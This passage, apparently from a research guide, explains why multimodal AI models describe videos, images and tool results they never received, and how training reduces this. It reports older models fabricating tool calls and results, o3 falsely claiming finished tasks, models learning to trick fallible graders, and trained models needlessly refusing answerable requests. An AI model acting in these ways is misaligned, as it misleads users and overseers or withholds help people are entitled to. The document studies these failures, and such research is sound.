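Anthropic calls the same problem *input hallucination*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside guide to the system card for Anthropic's model *Claude Mythos Preview*, describes a two-part test that the company ran on the model in 2026. Each part has 500 prompts. In the first, the user asks for something that requires a tool the model does not have, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. In the second, context is missing because the prompt mentions an attachment that is not there or contains a placeholder that nobody filled in.

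Both kinds of failure occur with video. A model is missing a capability when it cannot open a pasted link, and missing context when an upload fails without notice. According to the guide, earlier Claude models often responded to a missing capability by writing a fake tool call and a fake result, whereas Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. With a video link, the earlier models' behaviour would produce an invented transcript and an apparent record of fetching it.

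Anthropic reports the percentage of responses *without* a hallucination, so higher is better, whereas OpenAI reports the failure rate. Claude Mythos Preview scored 84.8 percent on missing capabilities and 93.8 percent on missing context, which means it failed about 15 percent and 6 percent of the time, respectively.

Earlier models did far worse on missing capabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.1 percent and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored only 26.0 percent, so it invented something in almost three-quarters of its responses. The best earlier score on missing capabilities was 61.8 percent, from Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's smallest model line. On missing context, the best earlier score was 80.8 percent, from Sonnet 4.6. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more honest about what it lacks, and an update can make the problem worse, as it did between Opus 4.5 and Opus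 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.7, also from 2026, scored 89.5 percent on missing capabilities, better than Mythos Preview, and 91.8 percent on missing context, slightly worse. With 500 prompts in each part, the two-point gap on missing context could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the nine-point drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

### What carries over to video

None of these tests removed a video and counted how often models described it anyway. Phantom-0 uses still images, OpenAI's missing-input test uses charts, and the broken-tool tests cover searching and browsing. Asadi and colleagues removed the frames from two video benchmarks, but there they counted correct answers, not answers that failed to mention the missing frames.

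Models should make the same basic mistake with missing videos, since a language model receives a video as a series of images, a transcript or both. Without them, the model is left with a text question that presupposes them, as in Phantom-0. The rate could still be quite different. Video requests often give a model more to build on, such as a title, a speaker's name or a description of the scene the user is interested in. They also tend to ask for quotations and timecodes, which may push a model towards a fixed format. Both would tend to raise the rate.

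Other things could lower the rate for video. ChatGPT and Claude do not take video directly, and their makers could train them to say so whenever someone sends one. It may be easier for a model to learn that it can never watch a video than to check whether an image has arrived each time someone asks about one. Bard's replies in GDELT's test show the right behaviour, though Bard is now a very old model. Without a direct measurement, there is no good reason to apply the 60 percent from Phantom-0 or the 9 percent from OpenAI's tests to video.

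Partial access is a bigger gap in the evidence. In the missing-image tests, the whole image is gone, so any description of it must be invented. A model that has only a lecture's transcript can describe what was said, and goes wrong only if it describes the slides as if it had seen them. A model that received the first twenty minutes of an hour-long recording can answer everything correctly until someone asks how the recording ended. To test this, a researcher would need to remove part of a video, ask about both the missing part and the rest, and check whether the model could tell them apart. A model that refused every question would look perfect in Phantom-0 but do badly on this test, because it would also refuse the questions it could answer.

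Nor do the tests measure how often users will run into the problem. The chance that a request ends in an invented answer is the chance that the material is missing multiplied by the chance that the model answers anyway:

*P*(invented answer) = *P*(missing) × *P*(answers anyway, given that it is missing)

The tests estimate only how often a model answers when material is missing, not how often material is missing. If one video upload in 50 failed silently and the model answered half of those requests anyway, one request in 100 would get a fabricated answer. For an assistant that accepts no video and cannot open links, every video would be missing. Two assistants with the same score on a missing-input test could therefore give their users very different numbers of fabricated answers.

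OpenAI publishes one figure from real use. It had automatic monitors read the reasoning that its models wrote before answering, in large samples of ChatGPT traffic from trials before GPT-5.2's release. The monitors flagged deception in 1.6 percent of the traffic for GPT-5.2, down from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1. The figure covers lying about what a tool returned and making up facts or citations, but also unrelated behaviour, such as claiming to be working in the background. The same report showed GPT-5.2 answering more questions about missing charts. The overall rate could still fall because few ordinary conversations probably involve a missing image. A lower overall rate therefore doesn't mean that a model is less likely to make up an answer when a file fails to upload.

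### Large gains and some reversals

Comparing models that the same company scored by the same rule is the safest way to judge the trend, and it shows large gains. Between o3 and GPT-5, the failure rate fell from 87 to 9 percent on missing charts and from 61 to 11 percent with broken tools. GPT-6 Astra failed to disclose a broken search a tenth as often as its predecessor. At Anthropic, the failure rate on missing capabilities fell from 74 percent for Opus 4.6 to about 15 percent for Mythos Preview.

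Anthropic has since reported further progress, but in less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports markedly less hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6, but its summary does not distinguish invented inputs from false facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task in an automated behavioural audit. Neither card's table of contents lists the two-part test separately, so these findings cannot simply be added to the series of scores that ends with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. None of these results cover Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described in November as the most powerful model in the world.

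Models that get better at reporting missing inputs also may not become more cautious elsewhere. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that had to be answered from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. So even if the model honestly reports a missing file, it may be less careful about a date or a name.

Newer versions of a model sometimes fabricate more than older ones, and the differences are too large to dismiss as noise. GPT-5.2 answered far more questions about missing charts than GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.6 invented tools and their results more often than Opus 4.5. Asadi and colleagues also found that the newest version of a model could have a higher average mirage rate than older versions, and suggested that further training may introduce the behaviour along with new skills. A good result therefore applies only to the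 version that the company tested, under the instructions it used. An organisation that relies on an assistant to report missing videos would need to remove some videos and test it again after each update.

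## Why do they guess instead of saying that they could not see it?

Models that invent footage do sometimes report that a video never arrived. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several reasons why models often guess instead. The explanations concern different things, from training examples to the software that passes the model a file, so more than one can be right.

### Low training loss without looking

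Developers teach a model to use images by training it on a very large number of examples, each with an image, a question and a correct answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training makes the correct answers more probable. Developers track this with the *loss*, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

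Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare two idealised models. One makes the best possible use of both the image and the question. The other ignores the image and makes the best possible use of the question alone. The average loss of the model that looks is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer *A* that remains when the question *Q* and the image *V* are both known. The average loss of the model that ignores the image is *H*(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

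*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

If the questions give away most of the answers, this difference is small, and training has little reason to prefer the model that looks.

Suppose the training data contain many questions like "Is there a dog in this picture?" and the answer is yes 95 percent of the time, because people mostly ask about things that are there. A model that ignores the pictures and always gives "yes" a probability of 95 percent has an average loss of 0.29 bits per question, compared with zero for a model that uses the pictures and is always right. If half the answers were no, a model that ignored the pictures would have an average loss of at least one bit.

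Asadi and colleagues had already suggested a similar explanation. Developers usually build image models on language models that have learned a great deal from text, so predicting the answer from the question alone may be the easiest way to get it right. To see how well this works, they trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

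Other kinds of questions reveal much less about their answers. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five models with and without the images. The images raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on questions about scanned documents, but by only one point on a set of expert medical questions. On academic questions about videos, the models averaged 39 percent without the frames and 49 percent with them. Without images, the models also declined far more often on the document questions (43 percent) than on the expert medical ones (3 percent), as the theory would predict. But this pattern almost vanished when the researchers analyzed multiple-choice and open-ended questions separately, so it may have more to do with the questions' format than with how much the images matter.

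As Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, the proof shows that the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores images, but not that training produces one. Current models clearly use images, since they gain 77 points from them. Even a model that uses every image it gets might invent one when there is none, so the theory needs another step.

### Filling in the likeliest picture

In the standard setup, every training question comes with the image it is about, and developers calculate the loss only on these examples. Two models that behave identically on them therefore have the same training loss, even if one says it cannot see anything when the image is missing and the other describes a cat. This kind of training does not favour the honest model.

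That much follows from the definition of the loss. Ahmed and colleagues then add an assumption about what the model does instead. They suppose that it answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v*

Here *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the probability of the image *v* given the question *q*, which the model learned from its training data. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the answer will be about that kind. People who ask what type of fracture an X-ray shows have usually attached an X-ray of a fracture, so the model describes a fracture. Images also tend to be collected because they show something notable. That could explain why Gemini 3 Pro so often diagnosed diseases from medical images that did not exist.

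The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Ahmed and colleagues gave it questions with an all-black image or the wrong image, and it answered as if it had the right one 45 percent of the time. After they trained it further on ordinary examples, all with the correct image, the rate rose to 96 percent, as one would expect if that training never penalises such answers. However, the answers in those examples were very short, typically three tokens, so the model may have learned to give a bare answer without commenting on the image. The automatic judge also counted more such cases than human annotators did, so both rates are probably too high.

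Nobody has observed a model averaging over likely images, and the premise about training data is too strong for current commercial models. GPT-5's training, for example, included requests with missing content. Ordinary text could also teach a model something about missing content, since many emails mention a forgotten attachment. Size matters too, since the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of the same Qwen model had rates of 39 and 28 percent, although their developer presumably trained them in much the same way as the 7-billion-parameter version.

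### Scoring that rewards a guess

Once a model has learned to produce plausible answers, the tests developers use to compare models can discourage it from withholding them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

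If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering in such an exam is *p*, and the score for abstaining is zero. Answering is therefore better whenever there is any chance of being right. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only above 75 percent confidence. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

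If a model never received the video and has no clues, a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns 0.25 points on average under the usual scoring, but loses 2 points on average with the penalty. An exact quotation with its timecode is much harder to guess, with perhaps one chance in a million of being right, but under the usual scoring a model still does better on average by guessing than by saying it could not see the video.

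Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI tested two of its small models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, so it almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and only 26 percent wrongly. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would average −0.51 points per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

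*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a successor to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, examined whether such scoring would lead a developer to reject a method that reduces errors. Four leading models each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. For Grok 4, this cut wrong answers from about 47 percent to 15 percent, but it also cut correct ones from 49 percent to 36 percent. A developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected the method, so this kind of selection can produce a model that guesses even if nobody wants one.

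This explanation fits guesses on hard questions better than guesses about missing inputs. Image benchmarks normally supply the images, so they don't directly reward answers about missing ones, and the habit of guessing would have to carry over from hard questions. Kalai and colleagues do apply the explanation to search tools, where a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

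Scoring is also a poor explanation for the false confidence. A grader that checks only whether the answer is right would give a guess the same point with or without a warning. The four models in the *Nature* experiment also did not simply follow the stated incentives. When the question stated scoring equivalent to a 3-point or 9-point penalty, they abstained more, but they still answered so often that each would have scored higher by never answering.

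### Answers that fool the grader

Reinforcement learning could account for the confidence. In this later stage of training, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model, and any of these can be wrong. OpenAI warned in its report on GPT-5 that models may learn to cheat or "trick" fallible graders, even when the models' own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

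A fallible grader can give a wrong answer that looks right as many points as a correct one, whereas a benchmark with an answer key rewards a guess only if it is correct. For example, to a grader that has to score summaries of a lecture without access to the recording, a fluent summary with quotations and timecodes would look like good work, while "I couldn't open the video" would look like a failure to do the task. Such a grader would also favour a confident tone over a hedge.

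The evidence that rewards cause this behaviour is indirect. OpenAI's o3, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, sometimes falsely claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks. Its successor GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure, did much better when charts were missing or tools were broken. This suggests that rewards can reduce the behaviour, but not that they caused it. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test. The behaviour can also get worse without any grader. Ahmed and colleagues raised the small Qwen model's rate to 96 percent just by training it to reproduce correct answers.

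### Instructions that leave no room for a warning

The user's instructions can also make an honest answer less likely. GPT-5.2 often answered questions about missing charts, which OpenAI partly blamed on strict format rules such as "Only output an integer". The model could not follow that rule and also report that the chart was missing. According to OpenAI, it prioritized the format.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much strict formats contribute to guessing. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of questions answered rose by about 55 percentage points for questions with strict formats and 20 for those with lenient ones. If whatever caused the 20-point rise affected both groups equally, strict formats would account for the other 35 points. The estimate is rough because the two groups contain different questions, and it doesn't explain the 20-point rise.

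Ahmed and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the prompt. They told the unmodified Qwen model to answer directly, give only the letter for multiple-choice questions, and leave out any explanation. The share of black or wrong images that it treated as the right image doubled from 45 to 90 percent. The model could still have refused under this instruction, but it almost never did.

Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence has had opposite effects in two tests. It made mirages more common in the test by Asadi and colleagues, but when Ahmed and colleagues used the same wording, the Qwen model's rate fell from 45 to 31 percent. One possible reason is that Asadi and colleagues supplied no image, whereas Ahmed and colleagues supplied a black or wrong one. The instruction may help when the model has an image to inspect, and do harm when it only implies that one exists.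 This remains a guess, because the two teams also tested different models. A user who adds "use only what is in the video" to a prompt can't count on it to prevent invention.

### Failures that never reach the model

A model can report a failure only if its input contains some sign of it. Asadi and colleagues list several ways an image can be lost without leaving such a sign. An upload may fail, a developer's program may omit the image from its request, or one program in a longer chain may drop it before the next one runs.

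A model could learn to detect a missing image by checking whether the input contains any image tokens. There may be no equally obvious sign with a video link, because the model often receives a page title or a "success" status instead of the video.

This part of the problem is the easiest to fix, since the software usually has the information and only needs to pass it to the model. GPT-5.2 failed much less often when it received explicit browsing errors than when charts were missing, which suggests that this helps.

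Silent failures cannot be the whole explanation, since o3 usually misled users even when OpenAI disabled its tools or made them return errors. An error message makes it possible for a model to admit the failure, but whether it does depends on its training.

### Does the model "know" that the input is missing?

If a model had detected that an image was missing and was guessing without saying so, telling it that the image was missing should make little difference. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In one condition, they left out the images without comment. In the other, they also told the model that there was no image and asked for its best guess.

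GPT-5.1 got fewer answers right on all three sets when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, one of the sets, it did worse in 23 of 30 academic subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess. Without that instruction, they think, it proceeds as if it had the image and describes what the image would show, and in doing so picks up patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing.

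The drop may have other causes. A model may reason less carefully when asked to guess. The three benchmarks are also public, so GPT-5.1 may have memorised some of the answers and may be more likely to recall them when the question is unaltered. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning a benchmark's name raised accuracy, which suggests memorisation. They acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from the model's answers rather than observing it.

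Researchers can examine a model's internal computations if its developer has published the model. As the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something about the input or the answer from these activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

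Ahmed and colleagues trained probes on the Qwen model's activations just before it answered or declined. Given one valid and one invalid image, the best probe distinguished them correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about whether the image was valid, yet the unmodified model still treated 45 percent of the invalid images as the right ones. Some of the probe's success may come from detecting black images, which made up a third of the invalid ones, rather than from detecting that the evidence for an answer was missing.

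### What *Mirage Probes* recovered

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model was ignoring an image it had been given. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, the same questions with and without the image. If the two responses were nearly the same, they labelled the one with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer when it had no image, they labelled its response with the image as not mirage-like. They also rephrased each question four times to find pairs of responses about the same image with opposite labels. This made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

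On questions combined from three benchmarks, a simple probe of this kind predicted the label 72 percent of the time for Ovis and 61 percent for Qwen, where chance was again 50 percent. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 65 and 52 percent. The activations therefore seem to contain some information that the words do not, but the probe's advantage is modest.

Another kind of probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image. It did far better, reaching 98 percent accuracy in one case. But the labels came largely from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and two nearly identical responses are likely to produce similar activations. Much of the accuracy could therefore come from how the researchers defined the labels.

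Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two mechanisms for mirages. With *textual biases*, the model answers from the question and general knowledge alone. With *spurious images*, when the question offers too few clues, the model forms an internal representation of a nonexistent picture and answers from that. For a video, "In what year did the moon landing in this documentary take place?" would tend to trigger the first mechanism, and "What colour is the presenter's jacket?" the second.

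Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans. Another model judged that 98 percent of the VQA-RAD questions that drew mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58 and 50 percent on the other two benchmarks. The researchers also measured how much a question's text raised Ovis's probability for the correct answer, compared with a prompt that just asked "What is the answer?" The text helped on the other two benchmarks but not on VQA-RAD. They conclude that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly come from spurious images, while those on the other benchmarks come from a mix of both mechanisms and are harder for one probe to detect.

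Separating the questions that need an image from those that don't did not make the probes more accurate on the mixed benchmarks, as it should have if there were two mechanisms. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that which questions need an image may differ between people and models, and they call the two mechanisms a hypothesis. Testing it would require altering the activations and checking whether the answers change. The probes also can't show whether a model detects that a video is missing, because the researchers labelled and tested responses to images that the model had received.

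### Deception or gap-filling?

OpenAI defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions, so whether an invented description counts depends on what the model wrote in its reasoning before it answered. For example, if the model wrote that a search had failed and then presented search results, its answer is deceptive. In ordinary use, OpenAI's automatic monitors flagged deception of this general kind in the reasoning behind about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. OpenAI estimates that 81 percent of such flags are correct.

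Asadi and colleagues found a different pattern with missing images. The reasoning usually described the nonexistent image too, and it read just like reasoning about a real one. An answer that follows from such reasoning represents it accurately, so most of these answers would not be deceptive by OpenAI's definition. But OpenAI has not applied that definition consistently. In its report on GPT-5.2, it listed the share of missing-chart questions that the model tried to answer as a "deception rate", regardless of what the reasoning contained.

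Some philosophers reject both the idea that models lie and the word "hallucination". Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater instead call the output of language models "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is produced with indifference to the truth. Critics have called that label misleading or a category mistake. Hetzscholdt's 2026 essay *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, which is labelled as written by Claude, cites the three philosophers' view and applies it to missing files. It argues that a model cannot be lying about a file it never received because it has no belief about the file. But an assistant that summarises a missing file also implies that it has read the file, and the model may well have information about whether it did. When a tool returns an error, for example, the model's input includes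 that error.

Gap-filling is the better description when nothing in the input or the reasoning indicates a failure. It fits the way invented details follow the question and GPT-5.1's lower scores when it was openly guessing. Deception is the better description when the model has received an error message, or has noted the failure in its reasoning, and its answer conceals the failure. The older Claude models that invented a tool call and its result are harder to classify. They gave a false account of their own actions, which meets OpenAI's definition of deception, but they may have been continuing a familiar text pattern in which a result follows a tool call.

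Better error messages should reduce gap-filling because they supply the missing information, but they would do little about a model that already has the information and leaves it out of its answer.

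## Can training make a model say that the video is missing?

Ordinary training examples come with their images, so they rarely teach a model to report that one is missing. Developers can teach this by deliberately withholding images and treating an honest report as the correct response. OpenAI rewarded such reports when training GPT-5, while several academic groups have trained models to imitate written refusals.

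### Rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI trained GPT-5 in three situations where its earlier reasoning models had often deceived users. In coding tasks, the model faced an obstacle it could not overcome, such as a missing network connection or far too much work. In other tasks, it needed a web browser or another tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. In the third situation, OpenAI deleted something important from the request, such as the image that a question was about. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

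Causing the failure deliberately also helps with grading, because a grader told that the video was missing can identify a fluent summary of it as invented.

GPT-5 was deceptive much less often than o3 when charts were missing or browsing tools were broken. In coding tasks, the deception rate fell from 47 to 17 percent, and GPT-5 did better on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new rewards, because OpenAI compared two finished models that differ in many other ways.

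These tests also cover only cases where a model should admit failure, so they would not show whether it had started declining requests it could fulfil.

### The cost of needless refusals

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests about videos, and 50 of the videos fail to arrive. Before training, it answers every request and so invents 50 answers. After training, it responds as follows (the numbers are invented):

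| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Video missing (50 requests) | 5 | 45 |
| Video present (950 requests) | 855 | 95 |

The model now invents answers for 10 percent of the missing videos and needlessly declines 10 percent of the requests where the video arrived. Although the rates are equal, training has prevented 45 invented answers but replaced 95 good answers with refusals. About two-thirds of the refusals are wrong, so users may learn to ignore them. A report that gave only the top row would show a 90 percent reduction in invented answers and omit the needless refusals. Training may still be worthwhile if an invented answer could do serious harm and a needless refusal only means uploading the file again.

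### Support completion

Ahmed and colleagues measured both errors for a method they call *support completion*, where "support" is a statistical term for the range of inputs that the training data cover. The method extends that range by showing the model each question four times, once each with the right image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and a wrong image of a different kind (such as a scanned document).

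The model learns to give the normal answer when it has the right image. For the black image, it learns to write "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." For both wrong images, it learns to write that it can't answer because the image does not show what the question asks about. The question is the same in all four versions, so the model cannot use the question's wording to decide when to decline.

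The training set has 12,000 examples, four for each of its 3,000 questions. The questions come from ten domains: two sets of chest X-rays, pathology, microscopy, medical expertise, academic subjects, documents, infographics, text in photographs, and frames from professional videos. Before this stage, Ahmed and colleagues train the part of the model that passes image information to the language model to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. On its own, that first stage raised the mirage rate in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45 to 73 percent.

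The researchers applied both stages to ten open models, in 15 training runs, and tested the models on 1,000 new questions. The original models treated between 45 and 88 percent of the black and wrong images as the right ones. After training, they did so for 3 to 18 percent. The automatic judge overcounts mirages, but estimates from human labels also show a large drop, from 39 to 12 percent for one Qwen run.

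The averages for four runs of the Qwen model show where the method works and what it costs:

| What the model received | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-black image | Treats it as the right image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Treats it as the right image | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Treats it as the right image | 37.5% | 24.4% |
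| Right image | Needlessly declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training almost eliminated mirages when the image was black, but reduced them much less when it was a wrong image of the same kind. If the same pattern holds for video, a trained model would report a black screen but might well accept a video of the wrong lecture.

With the right image, the Qwen model answered 47 percent of questions correctly before training and 46 to 53 percent afterwards, depending on the run. In a separate experiment, training on the right images alone raised accuracy from 49 to 56 percent, while training on all four versions raised it only to 52 percent. Practice with the benchmarks probably improved the answers, but needless refusals then took away part of the gain.

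The side effects of training also varied a great deal between runs of the same model. One run of InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of 13.5 percent and needlessly declined 6 percent of questions that came with the right image. Another run, which differed only in its random seed, had a mirage rate of 3 percent but needlessly declined 44 percent of those questions, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. A developer would therefore need to measure both mirages and needless refusals after every run.

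After training, a developer can adjust the balance between needless refusals and mirages by making the model less likely to begin a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut needless refusals from 29 to 10 percent and raised mirages from 6 to 10 percent. Training can also set this balance. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search the web, describes a method that gives a larger reward for declining questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. The method lowers that reward when the model declines too often and raises it when the model declines too rarely.

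A simple instruction can also reduce mirages without training. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original Qwen model to abstain where appropriate, mirages fell to 7 percent, close to the trained model's 6 percent in the same comparison. But the instructed model needlessly refused 38 percent of the questions with the right image, compared with 29 percent for the trained model.

### Questions that a video cannot answer

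*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention on 1,721 questions about 598 short, silent clips. If a clip shows the answer, the model should give it. If the clip shows only clues, the model should guess and admit its uncertainty. In one such clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next. If the clip contains nothing relevant, the model should refuse to answer.

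The researchers also removed the videos altogether, which measures the effect of a missing video directly, as the tests with missing images and charts could not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra declined only 5 percent of the unanswerable questions without a video, compared with 48 percent with one, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 16 percent, compared with 39 percent. The prompt had asked for an answer based only on the video. Some of the other responses given without a video may have been openly hedged guesses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that inspecting a video that lacks the answer triggers a refusal, so a model with no video to inspect answers anyway.

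They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways on the same 546 questions. One version learned to decline whenever the video did not show the answer, while the other learned to offer a hedged guess and explain it on the 147 questions where the video contained clues. In the results below, the prompt explicitly allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal.

| Question and response | Before training | Trained only to decline | Trained also to guess |
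|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence: declines | 86.8% | 99.2% | 87.3% |
| Clues only: declines | 51.3% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| Clues only: makes a suitable guess | 1.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Answer visible: needlessly declines | 2.7% | 15.7% | 2.1% |

The version trained only to decline became nearly perfect on questions without evidence, but it also refused far more questions that the video did answer. Training the model to guess as well avoided this side effect. When the prompt did not mention guessing or declining, the original model declined 11 percent of the questions without evidence. The version trained only to decline did so for 74 percent, and the version trained to do both declined 47 percent.

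This suggests that some needless refusals happen because models treat incomplete evidence as no evidence. An assistant trained to decline whenever anything was missing would, for example, refuse to summarize a lecture without the slides, even if it could write the summary from the transcript.

The training method also affects how often a model declines questions it could answer. In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained three older video models on 30,000 unanswerable and 30,000 answerable questions. They then measured how often each model declined questions it had answered correctly before training. Video-LLaVA declined half of these questions when it was trained to imitate written responses, but only 14 percent when it was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The second method also made it slightly worse at recognising unanswerable questions.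 The other two models showed the same trade-off, with a smaller drop in needless refusals.

### Gaps between frames and moments that never happened

Frame sampling can remove the evidence for an answer even when the upload works. In *VirtueBench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled each video at up to five levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames, and had people mark whether the selected frames still contained the answer. When the evidence was missing, the best of 25 models correctly declined to answer more than 70 percent of the time, and the worst almost never did. The models had been instructed not to guess. Without that instruction, the rate fell by nearly half for most of the models that had been able to decline.

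A related problem arises when a user asks for the timecode of a moment that isn't in the video. Developers usually train models for this task only on descriptions of moments that are in the video. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refuse*, trained three such models on 2,500 real descriptions and 7,500 altered ones. An altered description might change a man's red shirt to blue, or reverse the order of two actions.

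When the moment is in the video, the main reward is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct stretch of video, divided by the total time the two cover. If a scene runs from 2:00 to 2:20 and the model answers 2:10 to 2:30, they overlap for 10 seconds out of 30, so the reward is one-third. When the moment is absent, the model gets 1 if it gives no times and 0 if it gives any. It also gets rewards for explaining the mismatch and for working out the correct description.

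Lee and colleagues tested the models on people's descriptions of 100 real moments and 100 absent ones. They scored refusals using F1, which falls when a model fails to refuse absent moments or refuses real ones. After training, the three models' scores rose from 48 to 69, from 40 to 63 and from 46 to 59, out of 100. On a separate test with only real moments, the average overlap changed by less than one percentage point. The training therefore reduced invented timecodes with little loss of accuracy, but the models still made many mistakes.

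### Failures unlike those in training

Training to decline carries over fairly well to new subject matter. Ahmed and colleagues left each of the ten domains out of training in turn and tested the Qwen model on the missing one. The average mirage rate still fell from 45 to 9 percent, and the rate for video frames fell from 65 to 4 percent. On MMStar, an outside benchmark, mirages fell from 38 to 5 percent, while needless refusals rose only from 0.7 to 2.7 percent. However, when pathology was left out, the model needlessly declined 59 percent of the pathology questions. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on videos of people inside their homes, and its rate of suitable guesses rose just as much on recordings from wearable cameras.

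Training helps less with kinds of failure it didn't cover. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the Qwen model to decline only black images, it declined all of them but still treated 92 percent of the wrong images as right. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about the right image raised the overall mirage rate to 77 percent. The model had learned to decline certain questions without checking whether it had the evidence.

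Lee and colleagues similarly found that training on descriptions taken from unrelated videos did not help their model reject descriptions that differed from the video in one detail. Ahmed and colleagues, however, got equally low mirage rates with randomly chosen wrong images and with carefully selected ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since an altered description can be almost entirely correct, while a wrong image is still a different picture even if it shows the same kind of thing.

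Training made one of Zhang and colleagues' models worse at refusing blank videos. They taught it to guess under both the plain prompt and the prompt that offered three responses. It made more suitable guesses, but its refusal rate on blank videos fell from 99.5 to 63.5 percent. All its training questions were about real clips, so it had practised declining when a clip did not contain the answer, but not when the clip was blank.

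OpenAI's results also suggest limited transfer, since GPT-5 gained far less on AbstentionBench than on missing charts. The gains may not last from one version to the next. OpenAI says its safety measures for GPT-5.2 are largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, yet GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 when charts were missing.

The low mirage rates may also not apply when an upload fails completely, because none of the four versions in support completion leaves the image out. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that models could respond very differently to a black image and a missing one. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73 percent of questions when the clip was blank but only 5 percent when there was no clip, although the two tests used different questions.

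A model trained with broken tools could learn to report errors without learning to check whether the text it received is a transcript. Such training may therefore not help when a video link returns a page title and the status "success". Developers could collect what their own tools return for private, deleted and blocked videos, and train the model to state what it received. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tried a similar approach with text questions, rewarding a small model both for declining to answer and for correctly identifying the missing information. The model improved at both and still performed well on questions it could answer.

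## How can one tell whether a model used a video it was given?

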